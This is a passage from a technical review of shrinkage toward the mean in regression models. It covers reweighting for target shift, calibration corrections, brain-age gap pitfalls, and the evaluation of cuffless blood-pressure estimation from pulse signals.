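For blog comments, weighting every outcome value equally reduced the error on rare cases by 5% but raised the overall error by 66%. For the robot arm, both errors fell. The positions and motion of the joints nearly determine the torque, so there is little noise to pull predictions toward the training mean and little conflict between fitting rare and common values. Nothing comparable determines how many comments a blog post will attract, and predicting blood pressure from a pulse signal is closer to that case.

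### When balancing moves accuracy around

A conflict can arise even without noise if the number of training cases is fixed. In *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates*, Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a slope's factor of safety, which is below 1 for an unstable slope. A physics program calculates this factor from three properties of the slope, so the input determines the outcome exactly. Each run of the program supplies one training case, and they examined how to allocate a fixed number of runs.

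All the designs began with 300 cases spread evenly over the inputs. One design added 300 more of the same kind. The balanced design used a preliminary model to choose 300 additional cases that would even out the distribution of the factor of safety on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 6. The team repeated the additions five times and tested two kinds of tree-based model on two test sets. They judged the designs mainly on slopes with a factor of safety between 0.5 and 2, the range where engineers make decisions.

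Balancing showed no demonstrable gain there, and it was worse in one of the four combinations of model and test set. It improved predictions between 0.5 and 1 but worsened them between 1 and 2. This is because the even design had given 11% to 12% of the cases to unstable slopes and 35% to 37% to slopes between 1 and 2. A flat logarithmic target gives each doubling of the factor 27.9%, so balancing gave more cases to the unstable slopes and fewer to those between 1 and 2.

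To check whether the preliminary model's errors caused this change in accuracy, the team also solved 22,000 cases in advance and drew a training set that met the target exactly. Accuracy still moved the same way in three of the four combinations. The test covers only one simple kind of slope and adds cases instead of reweighting them, but it shows that the rare region is not necessarily the one that matters for decisions.

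### Who should bear the errors

One argument for flat weighting is fairness. The conditional mean has an RMSE of 26 at a true SBP of 170, compared with 7.5 at 120. A patient with dangerously high pressure could reasonably object that the device works well mainly for people who don't need it. The raw reading has an RMSE of 15 at both pressures.

Flat weighting also makes sense when nobody knows the deployment population. The raw reading's RMSE is 15 in any clinic with the same sensor, and over an unlimited range of pressures no rule has a lower worst-case RMSE. A rule that shrinks readings toward 120 can have an arbitrarily large RMSE in a population far from 120.

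The raw reading is less accurate than the conditional mean for 92% of the training population. It also makes more people seem ill. About 9% of that population has a true SBP above 140, but the raw reading puts 17% above 140, while the conditional mean puts only 3% above it.

Average squared error may still be the wrong measure, since missing a pressure of 170 does more harm than misjudging one of 120 by the same amount. A developer can put that into the training directly by choosing a cost c(y) for errors at each pressure and minimising

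E_dep[c(y) · (y − f(x))²],

which means weighting each training patient by c(y) · w(y). Flat weighting is the special case c(y) = 1/p_dep(y), in which errors matter in proportion to how rare the patient is. If the training and deployment populations match, an error at 170 then costs 259 times as much as the same error at 120. An error at 70 costs exactly as much as one at 170, because both are equally rare. At the hypertension clinic, where the average is 140, an error at 170 costs only three times as much as one at 140. Few doctors would choose costs that depend on who else is in the waiting room.

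## Correcting the shrinkage without reweighting

Reweighting requires the training data and a new fit. A hospital that has bought a finished device cannot do this, but it can still adjust the predictions. One adjustment adapts the model to a new population. Several others remove the shrinkage, so that predictions are right on average at every true pressure, but they increase the overall error.

### Tilting the predictive distribution

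Some models output a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single number. Bayes' rule gave p_dep(y | x) ∝ w(y) · p_train(y | x), so the hospital can multiply each outcome's probability by its importance weight and then rescale the results to add up to 1. The mean of the new distribution is the best prediction for the new population. Saerens and colleagues adjust a classifier's probabilities in the same way.

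In the running example, the training population's distribution for a reading of 170 mmHg is normal with mean 145 mmHg and SD 10.6 mmHg. Tilting this distribution to the clinic's population gives the last column.

| True SBP | Probability before tilting | Probability after tilting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 130 | 8% | 1% |
| 130–150 | 60% | 21% |
| 150–170 | 31% | 59% |
| Above 170 | 1% | 18% |
| Mean prediction | 145 | 159 |

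The new prediction is the same as the one from perfectly weighted training, and no small group of patients dominates the fit. But the method relies on the tails of the model's distribution. Here it raises the chance of a pressure above 170 from 0.9% to 18%, so a small error in the tail becomes a large one. If the model were overconfident, with an SD of 7 instead of 10.6, the tilted prediction would be 150. If the SD were 14, the prediction would be 176. The hospital should therefore check the model's SD on patients with known pressures before tilting any predictions.

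Tilting removes only the error caused by the change of population. Patients at 170 still get an average prediction of 159, because even the best predictor for the clinic shrinks its predictions toward the mean.

### Dividing out the shrinkage factor

Linear calibration removes the rest. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, the study of satellite poverty maps, describes the steps. The developer takes labelled cases that the model did not train on, fits the line

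prediction = k · y + m,

and inverts it:

corrected prediction = (prediction − m) / k.

The correction requires regressing the predictions on the outcomes. A developer who regressed the outcomes on the predictions of a well-fitted model would find a slope of 1 and conclude that nothing needed correcting.

In the running example k is 0.5 and m is 60, so a prediction of 145 becomes 170, and the corrected prediction is the sensor's raw reading. The line describes the predictions for people who share a true pressure. Target shift doesn't change those predictions, so the same k and m are right at the clinic, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the pressures there.

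This holds only if the relation is a straight line and the inputs relate to the target in the same way in both datasets. *MRI‐informed cortical features for brain age prediction in age‐specific adulthoods* predicted age from brain scans and found that a correction fitted to the training sample made predictions worse in groups with narrower age ranges. R² fell from 0.16 to −0.35 among people aged 18 to 38 and from 0.48 to −0.40 among those aged 58 to 78, perhaps because one line did not fit both ends of adulthood.

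The cost of the correction follows from the earlier result that k equals R² for the conditional mean. Dividing by R² gives the predictions a variance of Var(y)/R² and a covariance with the outcome of Var(y). The mean squared error is then

Var(y)/R² − Var(y) = Var(y) · (1 − R²)/R²,

compared with Var(y) · (1 − R²) before. The correction multiplies the mean squared error by 1/R². At an R² of 0.9 this adds 11%, and at 0.5 it doubles the error. Below 0.5, the corrected predictions have a larger squared error than giving everyone the population mean.

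### Using the density of the predictions

A single line stretches all predictions by the same factor. If the outcomes form two clusters, though, a model may pull each prediction toward the nearer cluster. Tweedie's correction, which the satellite study adapts from a formula of the 1950s, allows for this:

corrected prediction = ŷ − σ² · (d/dŷ) log p(ŷ).

Here ŷ is the prediction, p is the density of the model's predictions, and σ is the standard deviation of the residual y − ŷ. The derivative is negative to the right of a peak in the density and positive to the left, so subtracting it pushes predictions away from the peak. Predictions stay the same where the density is flat.

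The method assumes that the residual, the true outcome minus the prediction, is normal with the same variance σ² at every prediction. By Tweedie's formula, the average prediction among people with true outcome y is then y plus σ² times the slope of log p_Y at y, where p_Y is the density of true outcomes. That slope equals the average slope of log p(ŷ), the log density of predictions, among the same people. Subtracting σ² times the slope of log p(ŷ) from each person's prediction therefore cancels the bias.

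In the running example, the predictions have a mean of 120 and a variance of 112.5, and σ² is also 112.5. At a prediction of 145, the slope of the log density is −25/112.5, so the correction adds 25 and gives 170, the same result as linear calibration. The density must come from the training population. If the clinic used the density of its own patients' predictions, which centre on 130, the corrected prediction would be 156.

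The satellite study compared the methods on simulated treatment effects. Its other two methods require more from the researcher. Prediction-powered inference measures the model's average error on newly labelled cases and subtracts it. The other method adds a training penalty for bias in the fifth of the outcome range where bias is largest.

| Method | Mean absolute error of the estimated effect | Slope of estimated against true effects |
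|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Training penalty | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% new labels | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Linear calibration | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The test on real data used about 69,000 survey clusters of 20 to 30 households in 30 African countries. A network predicted each cluster's wealth, on a scale from 0 to 100, from satellite images. R² was about 0.75 and the slope was 0.79. With the training penalty, the slope rose to 0.99, but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. By the 1/R² rule, rescaling the original predictions would have lowered R² to 0.67, so retraining gained little over rescaling.

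The researchers then applied Tweedie's correction to averages over local regions, which raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the mean absolute error from 2.67 to 2.39. They also compared villages in districts that had received aid projects with villages elsewhere, using the difference in surveyed wealth as the benchmark. With the correction, the error of the satellite-based differences fell from 0.69 to 0.57 points. Prediction-powered inference had an error of 0.73 with 10% new labels, but did better than Tweedie's correction when it had many more labels.

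These results come from random splits of the same surveys, so they don't show how the corrections behave in a new population. Both corrections also assume that a treatment affects the predictions only through the outcome. An aid project that builds a road changes the satellite image directly, and a drug that widens the arteries may change the pulse wave at a given blood pressure. Rescaling can't separate such an effect from a real change in the outcome.

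### Building the correction into the fit

Lee and Chen impose the slope during training. Their outcome-calibrated regression chooses the coefficients β of a linear model to minimise the squared error

Σ (y_i − x_i·β)²

subject to two conditions: the line through the predictions plotted against the true outcomes must have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The problem has an exact solution, and they show that it is the permitted rule whose predictions lie closest to those of ordinary least squares. For a model with an intercept, that rule is the least-squares prediction stretched around the mean by 1/R². Outcome-calibrated regression is then the same as linear calibration carried out on the training data.

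Their simulations agree with the 1/R² rule. Correcting the shrinkage raised the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.37 when the least-squares slope was 0.67, and from 0.98 to 2.96 when the slope was 0.34. The correction makes the slope 1 only in the training sample, so a model that overfits will still shrink its predictions for new people. A developer with a flexible model should therefore calibrate on held-out cases.

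Lee and Chen propose the method for brain-age research, among other uses, but tested it only on simulated data. In the test closest to that use, they regressed the predictions on another variable whose true coefficient was 0.5. The least-squares predictions gave estimates between 0.002 and 0.013, which suggests that the inputs carried almost no information about the outcome. The calibrated predictions gave estimates that averaged between 0.26 and 0.66, but the SD of the individual estimates was between 0.6 and 3.3, too large for the estimate from any one study to be useful.

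Ting's LatentNN works on the inputs instead. It gives each training example an extra adjustable number z_i, an estimate of what the sensor would have read without error, and minimises

Σ (y_i − f(z_i))² / σ_y² + Σ (x_i − z_i)² / σ_x²

over the network f and all the z_i together. The first sum rewards estimates from which the network can predict the outcome. The second keeps them close to the recorded readings, and does so more strictly when σ_x, the sensor's error, is small. Each z_i starts at the recorded reading and moves during training. The network thus learns how the outcome depends on the error-free input, and for a new patient it applies that relation to the reading as it stands.

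When the input error was as large as the spread (SD) of the true inputs, an ordinary network had a slope of about 0.5 and LatentNN one of about 1, averaged over eight runs. The slope had an SD of about 0.09 between runs, compared with 0.01 when the error was a tenth of the spread. With three related inputs instead of one, LatentNN had a slope of only 0.7 at the highest error, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary network. Ting concludes that the method works best when the input error is below about half the spread. The sensor in the running example is outside this limit because its error is as large as the spread.

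The developer must also know both error sizes. If σ_x is set too low, the method corrects too little, and if it is set too high, the method can correct too much. The method adds one parameter per input per example, or 5 million for 50,000 stars with 100 wavelengths each. Ting chose the weight decay that brought the slope nearest 1 on validation cases with known outcomes. A developer who has such cases could use them for linear calibration, which is far simpler. LatentNN is more useful when the relation is curved or the inputs differ in precision. It doesn't remove shrinkage from other sources, such as patients having the same pulse timing but different arteries.

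### Brain age and the leaked answer

Researchers who estimate people's ages from brain scans have debated these corrections for years. They study the brain age gap, the predicted age minus the true age, which they read as a sign that a brain is ageing quickly or slowly. Shrinkage distorts this gap by making older people's brains look young and younger people's brains look old. In *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE*, the correlation between the gap and age was −0.63.

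Butler, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Pitfalls in Brain Age Analyses*, consider the extreme case in which scans carry no information about age. If the training sample averages 10 years, the model predicts 10 for everyone, so the gap between predicted and actual age is −5 for a 15-year-old and 5 for a 5-year-old. An older group will therefore seem to have younger brains. They found a milder version in 862 young people with a history of mental illness. The gap had a correlation of −0.30 with scores on tests of complex thinking, but this fell to −0.01 after they removed the effect of age.

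Two corrections are common. Write the fitted line as predicted age = α · age + β. One correction is linear calibration, (predicted age − β)/α. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* uses this version. The other is

corrected age = predicted age + [age − (α · age + β)].

The second formula adds (1 − α) times the person's true age to the prediction. For the model that has no information about age, α is 0 and β is 10, so the "corrected" prediction is exactly the true age.

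Applied to the running example, it would give the blood pressure sensor an RMSE of 7.5 mmHg, when no rule that uses this reading alone can have an RMSE below 10.6. The correlation between prediction and truth would rise from 0.71 to 0.89. Butler and colleagues derive the inflated correlation for a linear model as

1 / √(1 + r²(1 − r²)),

where r is the original correlation. An r of 0 becomes 1.00, 0.3 becomes 0.96 and 0.9 becomes 0.93. They put the lowest possible value at about 0.918, but that is the result for an r of 0.5. The formula's minimum is 0.894, at an r of 0.71.

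Published results show the same inflation. Butler and colleagues cite one paper in which the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.99 after correction. De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, trained a model on scans of 37,156 people aged 45 to 82, and the correction raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.90 and cut the RMSE from 5.2 to 3.7 years. When they shuffled the ages of up to 75% of the participants to make the model worse, the correction improved the worst models most. Fitting the line on one half of the sample and applying it to the other half didn't prevent the inflation, because the formula still uses each test person's own age.

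*Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* almost certainly still uses the true ages in its correction, because the correction raised the correlation between predicted and true age from 0.87 to 0.92, which stretching and shifting the predictions cannot do. It also cut the mean absolute error from 1.55 to 1.41 years. *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis* reports a correction that nearly removed the link between gap and age (from −0.24 to −0.03) while the error rose slightly, from 2.81 to 2.89 years. A small rise is expected in theory. A fall in the error is a warning sign, unless the test group's average age differs from the training group's, in which case a legitimate correction can also reduce it.

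Using the true age to correct the gap is legitimate, because the researcher knows that age and the corrected gap compares a person's predicted age with the average prediction for people of the same age. The corrected gap equals the gap from linear calibration multiplied by α, so both rank people of the same age in the same order, but studies that use different formulas will report gaps of different sizes. Presenting the corrected ages as evidence of accuracy is a mistake. *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* avoids it by correcting the gaps and reporting accuracy only for the uncorrected predictions. For blood pressure, the formula has no use outside a test set, because anyone who knew the patient's true pressure would not need the prediction.

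### When the extra error is worth paying for

In the running example, linear calibration, Tweedie's correction, outcome-calibrated regression and LatentNN, when it succeeds, all give the raw reading. The table lists it alongside the other rules.

| Rule | Average prediction at a true SBP of 170 | RMSE, training population | RMSE, clinic | Apparent effect of a drug that lowers SBP by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
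| Trained model | 145 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 5 |
| Tilted to the clinic | 159 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 6.4 |
| Slope corrected to 1 | 170 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 10 |

The extra error has no benefit when the goal is a best guess about one person. A patient from the training population should get the trained model's prediction, and a patient at the clinic should get the tilted one. As with flat weighting, the slope-1 correction makes sense for an individual mainly when the patient's population is unknown. *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* similarly questions whether brain age corrections fitted to groups suit a clinic that assesses one patient at a time.

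The correction helps more with averages, because the extra noise cancels out as the group grows and the shrinkage does not. Suppose a researcher uses the sensor to estimate the average SBP of a village. If the true average is 140, which is 20 above the training mean, the corrected predictions have a smaller expected squared error than the uncorrected ones with as few as two people. If it is 125, it takes at least 28 people. This fits the satellite study, where the correction reduced the error of regional averages, although it should raise the error for a typical single location.

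Treatment effects are the clearest case for correction, because adding patients won't turn the apparent effect of 5 into 10. But correction doesn't make an effect easier to detect. With 100 patients in each group, the uncorrected estimate would be 5 with a standard error of 1.5, and the corrected estimate would be 10 with a standard error of 3. The ratio of estimate to standard error is the same, so a significance test gives the same result. According to the satellite study, shrinkage leads researchers to miss real effects, but when the shrinkage factor is uniform, the danger is that they will find an effect and judge it too small to matter.

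Neither version counts people with high pressure accurately. The trained model gives too low a count and the raw reading too high a count, as shown earlier for patients above 140. A model that outputs a full distribution for each person avoids this problem. The researcher can average the probability of being above 140 across everyone, and if the distributions are right for that population, the average is the true share, 9%.

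## Blood pressure from pulse signals: the errors and what reweighting changed

In the running example, the sensor's error is known and the patients' pressures follow a normal distribution. Researchers working with real pulse signals know neither the sensor's error nor the distribution of pressures in advance, so they have to infer the shrinkage from the errors of trained models.

### Errors by pressure band

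In *Assessment of deep learning based blood pressure prediction from PPG and rPPG*, Schrumpf, Aust and colleagues (2021) trained three neural networks on a million seven-second pulse segments from 3,750 hospital patients and tested them on other patients. As a baseline, they predicted the mean pressure of the training set for everyone. Two of the networks had slightly lower errors than the baseline for systolic pressure, and all three had errors close to the baseline for diastolic pressure. The researchers also grouped the errors by true systolic pressure in 10 mmHg bands. The error was smallest between 100 and 120 mmHg, where most of the data lay, and grew on either side as the data became sparser.

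Schrumpf and colleagues suggest that the networks reduce their training error by concentrating their predictions on the most common pressures. Even the best possible predictor has larger errors at the extremes, so this pattern doesn't prove that anything went wrong in training. The networks' narrow margin over the constant rule is more informative, because it means that R² was low, and a low R² brings strong shrinkage toward the mean even in a perfectly trained network.

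Data cleaning may have added to the problem. The team discarded every segment with an SBP outside 75 to 165 mmHg or a DBP outside 40 to 80 as implausible, although doctors commonly diagnose hypertension at a DBP of 90 or higher. Selecting on the outcome in this way makes the fitted relation too flat.

The networks were also adapted to pulse signals recovered from video of patients' faces, a much noisier source. With 14 patients, the best network had an SBP error of 13.0 mmHg, compared with 13.4 mmHg for the constant rule, and the other two networks did worse than the rule.

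### Similar pulses, different pressures

*SIFPBPNet* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to 33% of pulse segments with very similar shapes came from people with markedly different blood pressures. According to the paper, this ambiguity is why general models tend to regress toward the population mean.

They address this by giving the network more information about each person. They used data from 790 adults who recorded their pulse and cuff pressure three times a day for one to two months. One part of the network summarises ten days of a person's earlier pulse recordings, and a second part combines that summary with the current pulse. They trained the first part on 40% of the people, using tasks such as estimating age and detecting hypertension. They trained and tested the second part on the rest.

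On people it had not seen, the network had an SBP error (MAE) of 8.6 mmHg and an R² of 0.44, compared with 9.4 mmHg and 0.34 for the best of four other networks. Adding the summary of earlier recordings to those four networks raised their R² from 0.24–0.34 to 0.36–0.40. If the networks predict the conditional mean, R² is also the shrinkage factor. People whose SBP is 50 mmHg above average would then get predictions about 22 mmHg above average from the new network and 17 mmHg from the best of the others without the summary. The extra information reduces the shrinkage, as averaging several readings did in the running example, but more than half of the shrinkage remains.

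Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram* that researchers often train networks without first asking whether the pulse signal contains enough information about blood pressure. They also found that many papers let data leak from the training set into the test set, which makes the signal look more informative than it is. González, Hsieh and Chen (2023) tested 11 methods on four public datasets in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*, with splits designed to prevent leakage. According to Potail and colleagues, most of the methods were only modestly better than a constant guess on new patients, and some were no better.

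### Low errors in a narrow range

Errors seem much lower on a benchmark restricted to normal pressures. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods*, Mathew, Shen and colleagues (2026) selected adults of normal weight with an SBP between 90 and 130 mmHg and a DBP between 60 and 85, to avoid the confounding effects of disease. Their best network that used only the pulse signal had an SBP error of 6.4 mmHg on 62 unseen people.

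But the SD of SBP among those people was only 8.8 mmHg. If their pressures were normally distributed, always guessing the mean would give an MAE of about 7.0 mmHg. The network's R² was 0.21 for SBP, and no network had an R² above 0.09 for DBP. The restriction lowered the error by removing the patients who are hardest to predict, but it also removed most of the variation that a useful device would need to detect.

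Standards for blood-pressure devices specify which patients must take part in a test because, if the patients' pressures vary little, a device can meet the error limits without measuring anything. The universal standard, agreed by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), the European Society of Hypertension (ESH) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), limits the mean error to ±5 mmHg and the SD of the errors to 8 mmHg. The mean error is signed, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In the normal-pressure benchmark, the SD of DBP was 5.5 mmHg. A device that gave every person the average DBP would have a mean error of about 0 and an error SD of 5.5 mmHg, so it would satisfy both limits.

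For a well-fitted model tested on its own population, the SD of the errors is the SD of the outcome multiplied by √(1 − R²). The table shows the R² that a device needs, by this formula, to meet the limit of 8 mmHg for SBP. The last two rows are the hospital databases used in the main experiment below.

| Population | SD of SBP | R² needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with normal pressures (Mathew and colleagues) | 8.8 | 0.17 |
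| Adults measuring at home (Tang and colleagues) | 15.3 | 0.73 |
| Surgical patients (VitalDB) | 18.9 | 0.82 |
| Intensive-care patients (MIMIC) | 23.0 | 0.88 |

The standard sets quotas for extreme readings so that developers can't pass by testing on an easy population. For example, at least 5% of the reference readings must have an SBP of 100 mmHg or less, and at least 5% must have a DBP of 60 mmHg or less.

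### What a cuff calibration changes

One study seems to contradict the evidence of shrinkage. *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations* (van Vliet, Aalberts and colleagues, 2025) compared a wrist device's estimates with daily cuff measurements in 150 heart patients over 28 days. The table shows the SBP errors by blood pressure category.

| Category | Readings | Mean error | SD |
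|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,635 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Prehypertension | 1,997 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 410 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 45 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

The errors hardly rise with pressure, but only about 1% of the readings are in the highest category. The study fell short of its quota for low readings and met it only after raising the cutoffs for a low reading to 110 mmHg for SBP and 70 mmHg for DBP. Van Vliet and colleagues call for more research on patients with hypertension. The errors seem to be absolute values, so they don't indicate whether the device read too high or too low.

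The more important difference is that the device starts from three cuff measurements of each patient. It estimates how far the patient has moved from a known level, whereas the networks described so far had to estimate the level itself. Suppose that in the running example a patient's SBP varies around a usual level with an SD of 7.5 mmHg, and that cuff readings have established the usual level exactly. The best prediction is then

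prediction = usual level + 0.2 × (reading − usual level),

because the patient's own variation contributes 56 of the 281 units of variance in the readings. A patient with a usual SBP of 160 and a current SBP of 170 gets an average prediction of 162. That is 8 too low, compared with 25 too low without the cuff.

| Rule | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Sensor only | 10.6 |
| Usual level from the cuff only | 7.5 |
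| Both | 6.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the cuff calibration. Shrinkage is also stronger, with a factor of 0.2 instead of 0.5, but it now pulls predictions toward the patient's usual level. If a drug lowered the patient's SBP by 10 mmHg, the calibrated prediction would fall by only 2 mmHg. The ESH recommends testing whether a cuffless device tracks blood pressure changes when treatment changes, but van Vliet and colleagues did not run this test. Their result is useful because it shows that predictions for calibrated patients stay in the right range for a month, but it gives little information about shrinkage.

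A model can also be calibrated by accident, when the same people supply both training and test segments. Potail and colleagues note that some earlier work in effect treated this leakage as calibration.

### The main experiment

Moulaeifard and colleagues carried out the most extensive test of reweighting on pulse signals. Their training data came from PulseDB, which Wang, Mohseni and colleagues (2023) assembled because earlier studies had used different patients and cleaning steps and were hard to compare. It contains 5.2 million ten-second segments from 5,361 people, taken from intensive-care records in MIMIC and surgery records in VitalDB. The review *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* lists MIMIC as the most common data source in this field, with 31 studies.

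The team built nine training sets by combining three sources (MIMIC, VitalDB and both together) with three designs:

- **Calib:** the same people appear in the training and test sets.
- **CalibFree:** the test people are new.
- **AAMI:** the test people are new, and their pressures include many more extremes, as the device standard requires.

They then tested the networks from each training set on all nine test sets and on the four external datasets from González and colleagues. Sensors and UCI come from MIMIC's intensive-care records, PPGBP has data from 218 people with cardiovascular conditions, and BCG has data from 40 mostly healthy people.

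They first compared five kinds of network with a baseline that always predicts the training set's median pressure. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) for systolic blood pressure (SBP) when the data come from both sources.

| Test design | Constant guess | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calib | 16.7 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| CalibFree | 16.5 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| AAMI | 25.5 | 18.2 | 20.5 |

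The five networks' errors on new people differ by only 0.4 mmHg, although the networks range from a few layers to 101. Their designs matter much more when the test people also appear in the training data. We would expect this if accuracy on new people is limited by the information in the pulse signal, which a larger network cannot increase. If the errors and the pressures were normally distributed, an error of 13.7 mmHg, against 16.5 for always predicting the mean, would correspond to an R² of about 0.3.

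On the AAMI test sets, the average prediction was typically more than 10 mmHg too low, and more than 15 for some networks. On the other test sets, the average error was generally within 5 mmHg of zero. Moulaeifard and colleagues attribute the difference to the AAMI test sets having higher pressures than the training sets. The constant guess had a bias of similar size, which supports this explanation.

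They next asked whether the error rises with the distance between the training and test pressures. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, the average number of mmHg by which pressures in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. They tested the network trained on VitalDB's CalibFree set on the four external datasets and on new MIMIC patients. The error rose with the distance, which fits target shift, but the comparison has only five points, and datasets with different pressures may also differ in their sensors and patients.

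### A weight with a floor

Moulaeifard and colleagues divided the range of pressures into bins and gave each training segment in bin i the weight

w_i = max(1, h_dep,i / h_train,i),

where h_dep,i and h_train,i are the shares of the deployment set and the training set in that bin. They used separate weights for the SBP and DBP errors and added the two weighted errors together.

The floor of 1 changes the population that the network is trained for. The weighted density of outcomes is

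p_train(y) · max(1, p_dep(y) / p_train(y)) = max(p_train(y), p_dep(y)).

With unlimited data, the network thus learns the conditional mean for a population whose density at each pressure is proportional to the larger of the two densities. The weights keep every training patient and count those at pressures more common in deployment more heavily. The weighted distribution of pressures is the same whether the network is trained on VitalDB with weights for MIMIC or on MIMIC with weights for VitalDB.

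In the running example, the clinic has a higher density than the training data at pressures above about 133 mmHg. The floored weights in effect add 44 patients above that pressure for every 100 training patients. The reweighted population has a mean of 131 mmHg and an SD of 22, while the clinic has a mean of 140 and an SD of 20.

| Weights | Prediction for a reading of 120 | Prediction for a reading of 170 | Clinic RMSE |
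|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 145 | 16.0 |
| With the floor | 122 | 159 | 12.5 |
| Correct | 127 | 159 | 12.0 |

The floor does little harm here. Predictions for high readings are almost the same as with correct weights, and predictions for low readings stay close to the unweighted ones. Floored weights are only mildly wrong, and the floor does not limit the largest weights.

Moulaeifard and colleagues calculated h_dep from the test set's own pressures. They used only the histogram, not the pressure of any individual segment, and they expect developers to have such a histogram in practice. Still, a developer would usually have to estimate it, so the experiment shows roughly what floored weights can do when the deployment distribution is known exactly. They leave open whether a fixed distribution, such as a flat one or one from a population survey, would help when the deployment distribution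 is unknown.

### Results within PulseDB

Weighting lowered the error in 81 of 153 comparisons within PulseDB, counting SBP and DBP separately. The mean improvement was 0.36 mmHg for SBP and 0.27 mmHg for DBP, but these averages need a closer look because slightly more than half of the comparisons improved.

A single comparison accounts for more than a third of the SBP gain. A network trained on VitalDB's Calib set and tested on MIMIC's Calib set had an error of 20.7 mmHg without weights and 10.2 with them, which is close to the 9.5 that a network reaches when trained on those same MIMIC patients. On MIMIC's CalibFree set, the weights reduced the error of the same kind of network only from 19.7 to 19.1. Weights calculated from a histogram of pressures can't teach a network to recognise patients who weren't in its training data, so the 10.2 probably comes from a mistake in the run or in the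 table.

Most of the remaining gain comes from the AAMI test sets, where the pressures differ most from those in training.

| Test sets | Comparisons | Mean change in SBP error |
|---|---|---|
| AAMI | 24 | −0.67 |
| Calib and CalibFree | 48 | −0.26 |
| Calib and CalibFree, without the doubtful comparison | 47 | −0.05 |

The table omits the nine networks that the team tested on the test set paired with their training set, because the reported errors there are the same with and without weights. Three of the nine are AAMI cases, which would have been among the cleanest tests of target shift because training and test pressures differ greatly while the patients come from the same hospitals. The closest substitutes are the six networks trained on a Calib or CalibFree set and tested on the AAMI set from the same source. Weighting changed their errors by between −2.5 and +0.5 mmHg (mean −0.7), on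 errors of about 17 to 20 mmHg.

These changes have the sign that theory predicts, but they are small. This may be because few training patients have extreme pressures, or because a network trained in many small steps responds only partly to the weights on its training examples. Random variation between training runs may also contribute, since each combination of training and test set needs its own run. The team's bootstrap analysis doesn't capture this variation because it resamples the test set.

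### Results on external data

On the external datasets, weighting lowered the error in 40 of 72 comparisons. The mean reduction was 2.66 mmHg for SBP and 0.86 mmHg for DBP. The SBP reduction varied by training source.

| Training source | Mean error without weights | Mean error with weights | Change | Comparisons improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 34.0 | 23.7 | −10.3 | 10 of 12 |
| VitalDB | 19.1 | 17.8 | −1.3 | 6 of 12 |
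| Both | 22.0 | 25.7 | +3.7 | 5 of 12 |

Almost all of the overall gain comes from networks trained on MIMIC, which had by far the largest errors before weighting. Even after weighting, they did worse than unweighted networks trained on VitalDB, so the choice of training data mattered more than the weights. For networks trained on both sources, weighting increased the average error.

Reweighting may have harmed the combined networks by shifting their training data toward MIMIC, the source that transfers badly. Three of the external datasets have higher mean pressures than the combined training set, so reweighting emphasises training segments with high SBP. MIMIC patients have higher and more variable pressures than VitalDB patients, and if both distributions are normal, about five in six of the combined segments above 160 mmHg come from MIMIC. Consistent with this explanation, the combined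 networks' error rose by an average of 6.0 mmHg on the three datasets with higher pressures and fell by 3.1 mmHg on BCG, whose mean SBP is about the same as in training.

Moulaeifard and colleagues recommend training on VitalDB's AAMI set. The network trained on this set with weights had errors of 17.0 mmHg on Sensors, 19.8 on UCI, 17.2 on PPGBP and 10.0 on BCG. They note that on some of these datasets it matched networks trained on the external data itself.

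Guessing the test set's mean for everyone is a harder baseline to beat, and anyone who has the test set's histogram can also estimate its mean. If the pressures were normally distributed, this guess would give an MAE of about 17.4 mmHg on Sensors, 16.4 on PPGBP and 12.2 on BCG. The weighted network clearly beats it only on BCG.

### Errors too large for shrinkage

A model that shrinks its predictions completely gives everyone the training mean. We can use this to check whether shrinkage explains the errors of the MIMIC-trained networks. The mean SBP in the MIMIC data is 123 mmHg. If we guess 123 for everyone in a dataset, the RMSE is

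√(SD² + (mean − 123)²),

and the MAE can't be larger than the RMSE, whatever the shape of the distribution.

| External dataset | Mean SBP (SD) | Highest possible MAE of a constant guess of 123 | MAE of the MIMIC-trained networks | MAE of the VitalDB-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 134 (21.8) | 24.4 | 33–41 | 16–20 |
| UCI | 132 (11.2) | 13.9 | 41–45 | 20–25 |
| PPGBP | 128 (20.5) | 21.0 | 33–36 | 19–27 |
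| BCG | 121 (15.3) | 15.5 | 17–27 | 10–18 |

On the first three datasets, the MIMIC-trained networks had errors of 33 to 45 mmHg, far above what a constant guess would give. The published SD for UCI looks too small, because networks that González and colleagues trained on UCI itself had errors of 16.6 and 21.9 mmHg. But even if the SD were twice as large, a constant guess would have an error of at most 23.8 mmHg, still well below the MIMIC-trained networks' 41 mmHg.

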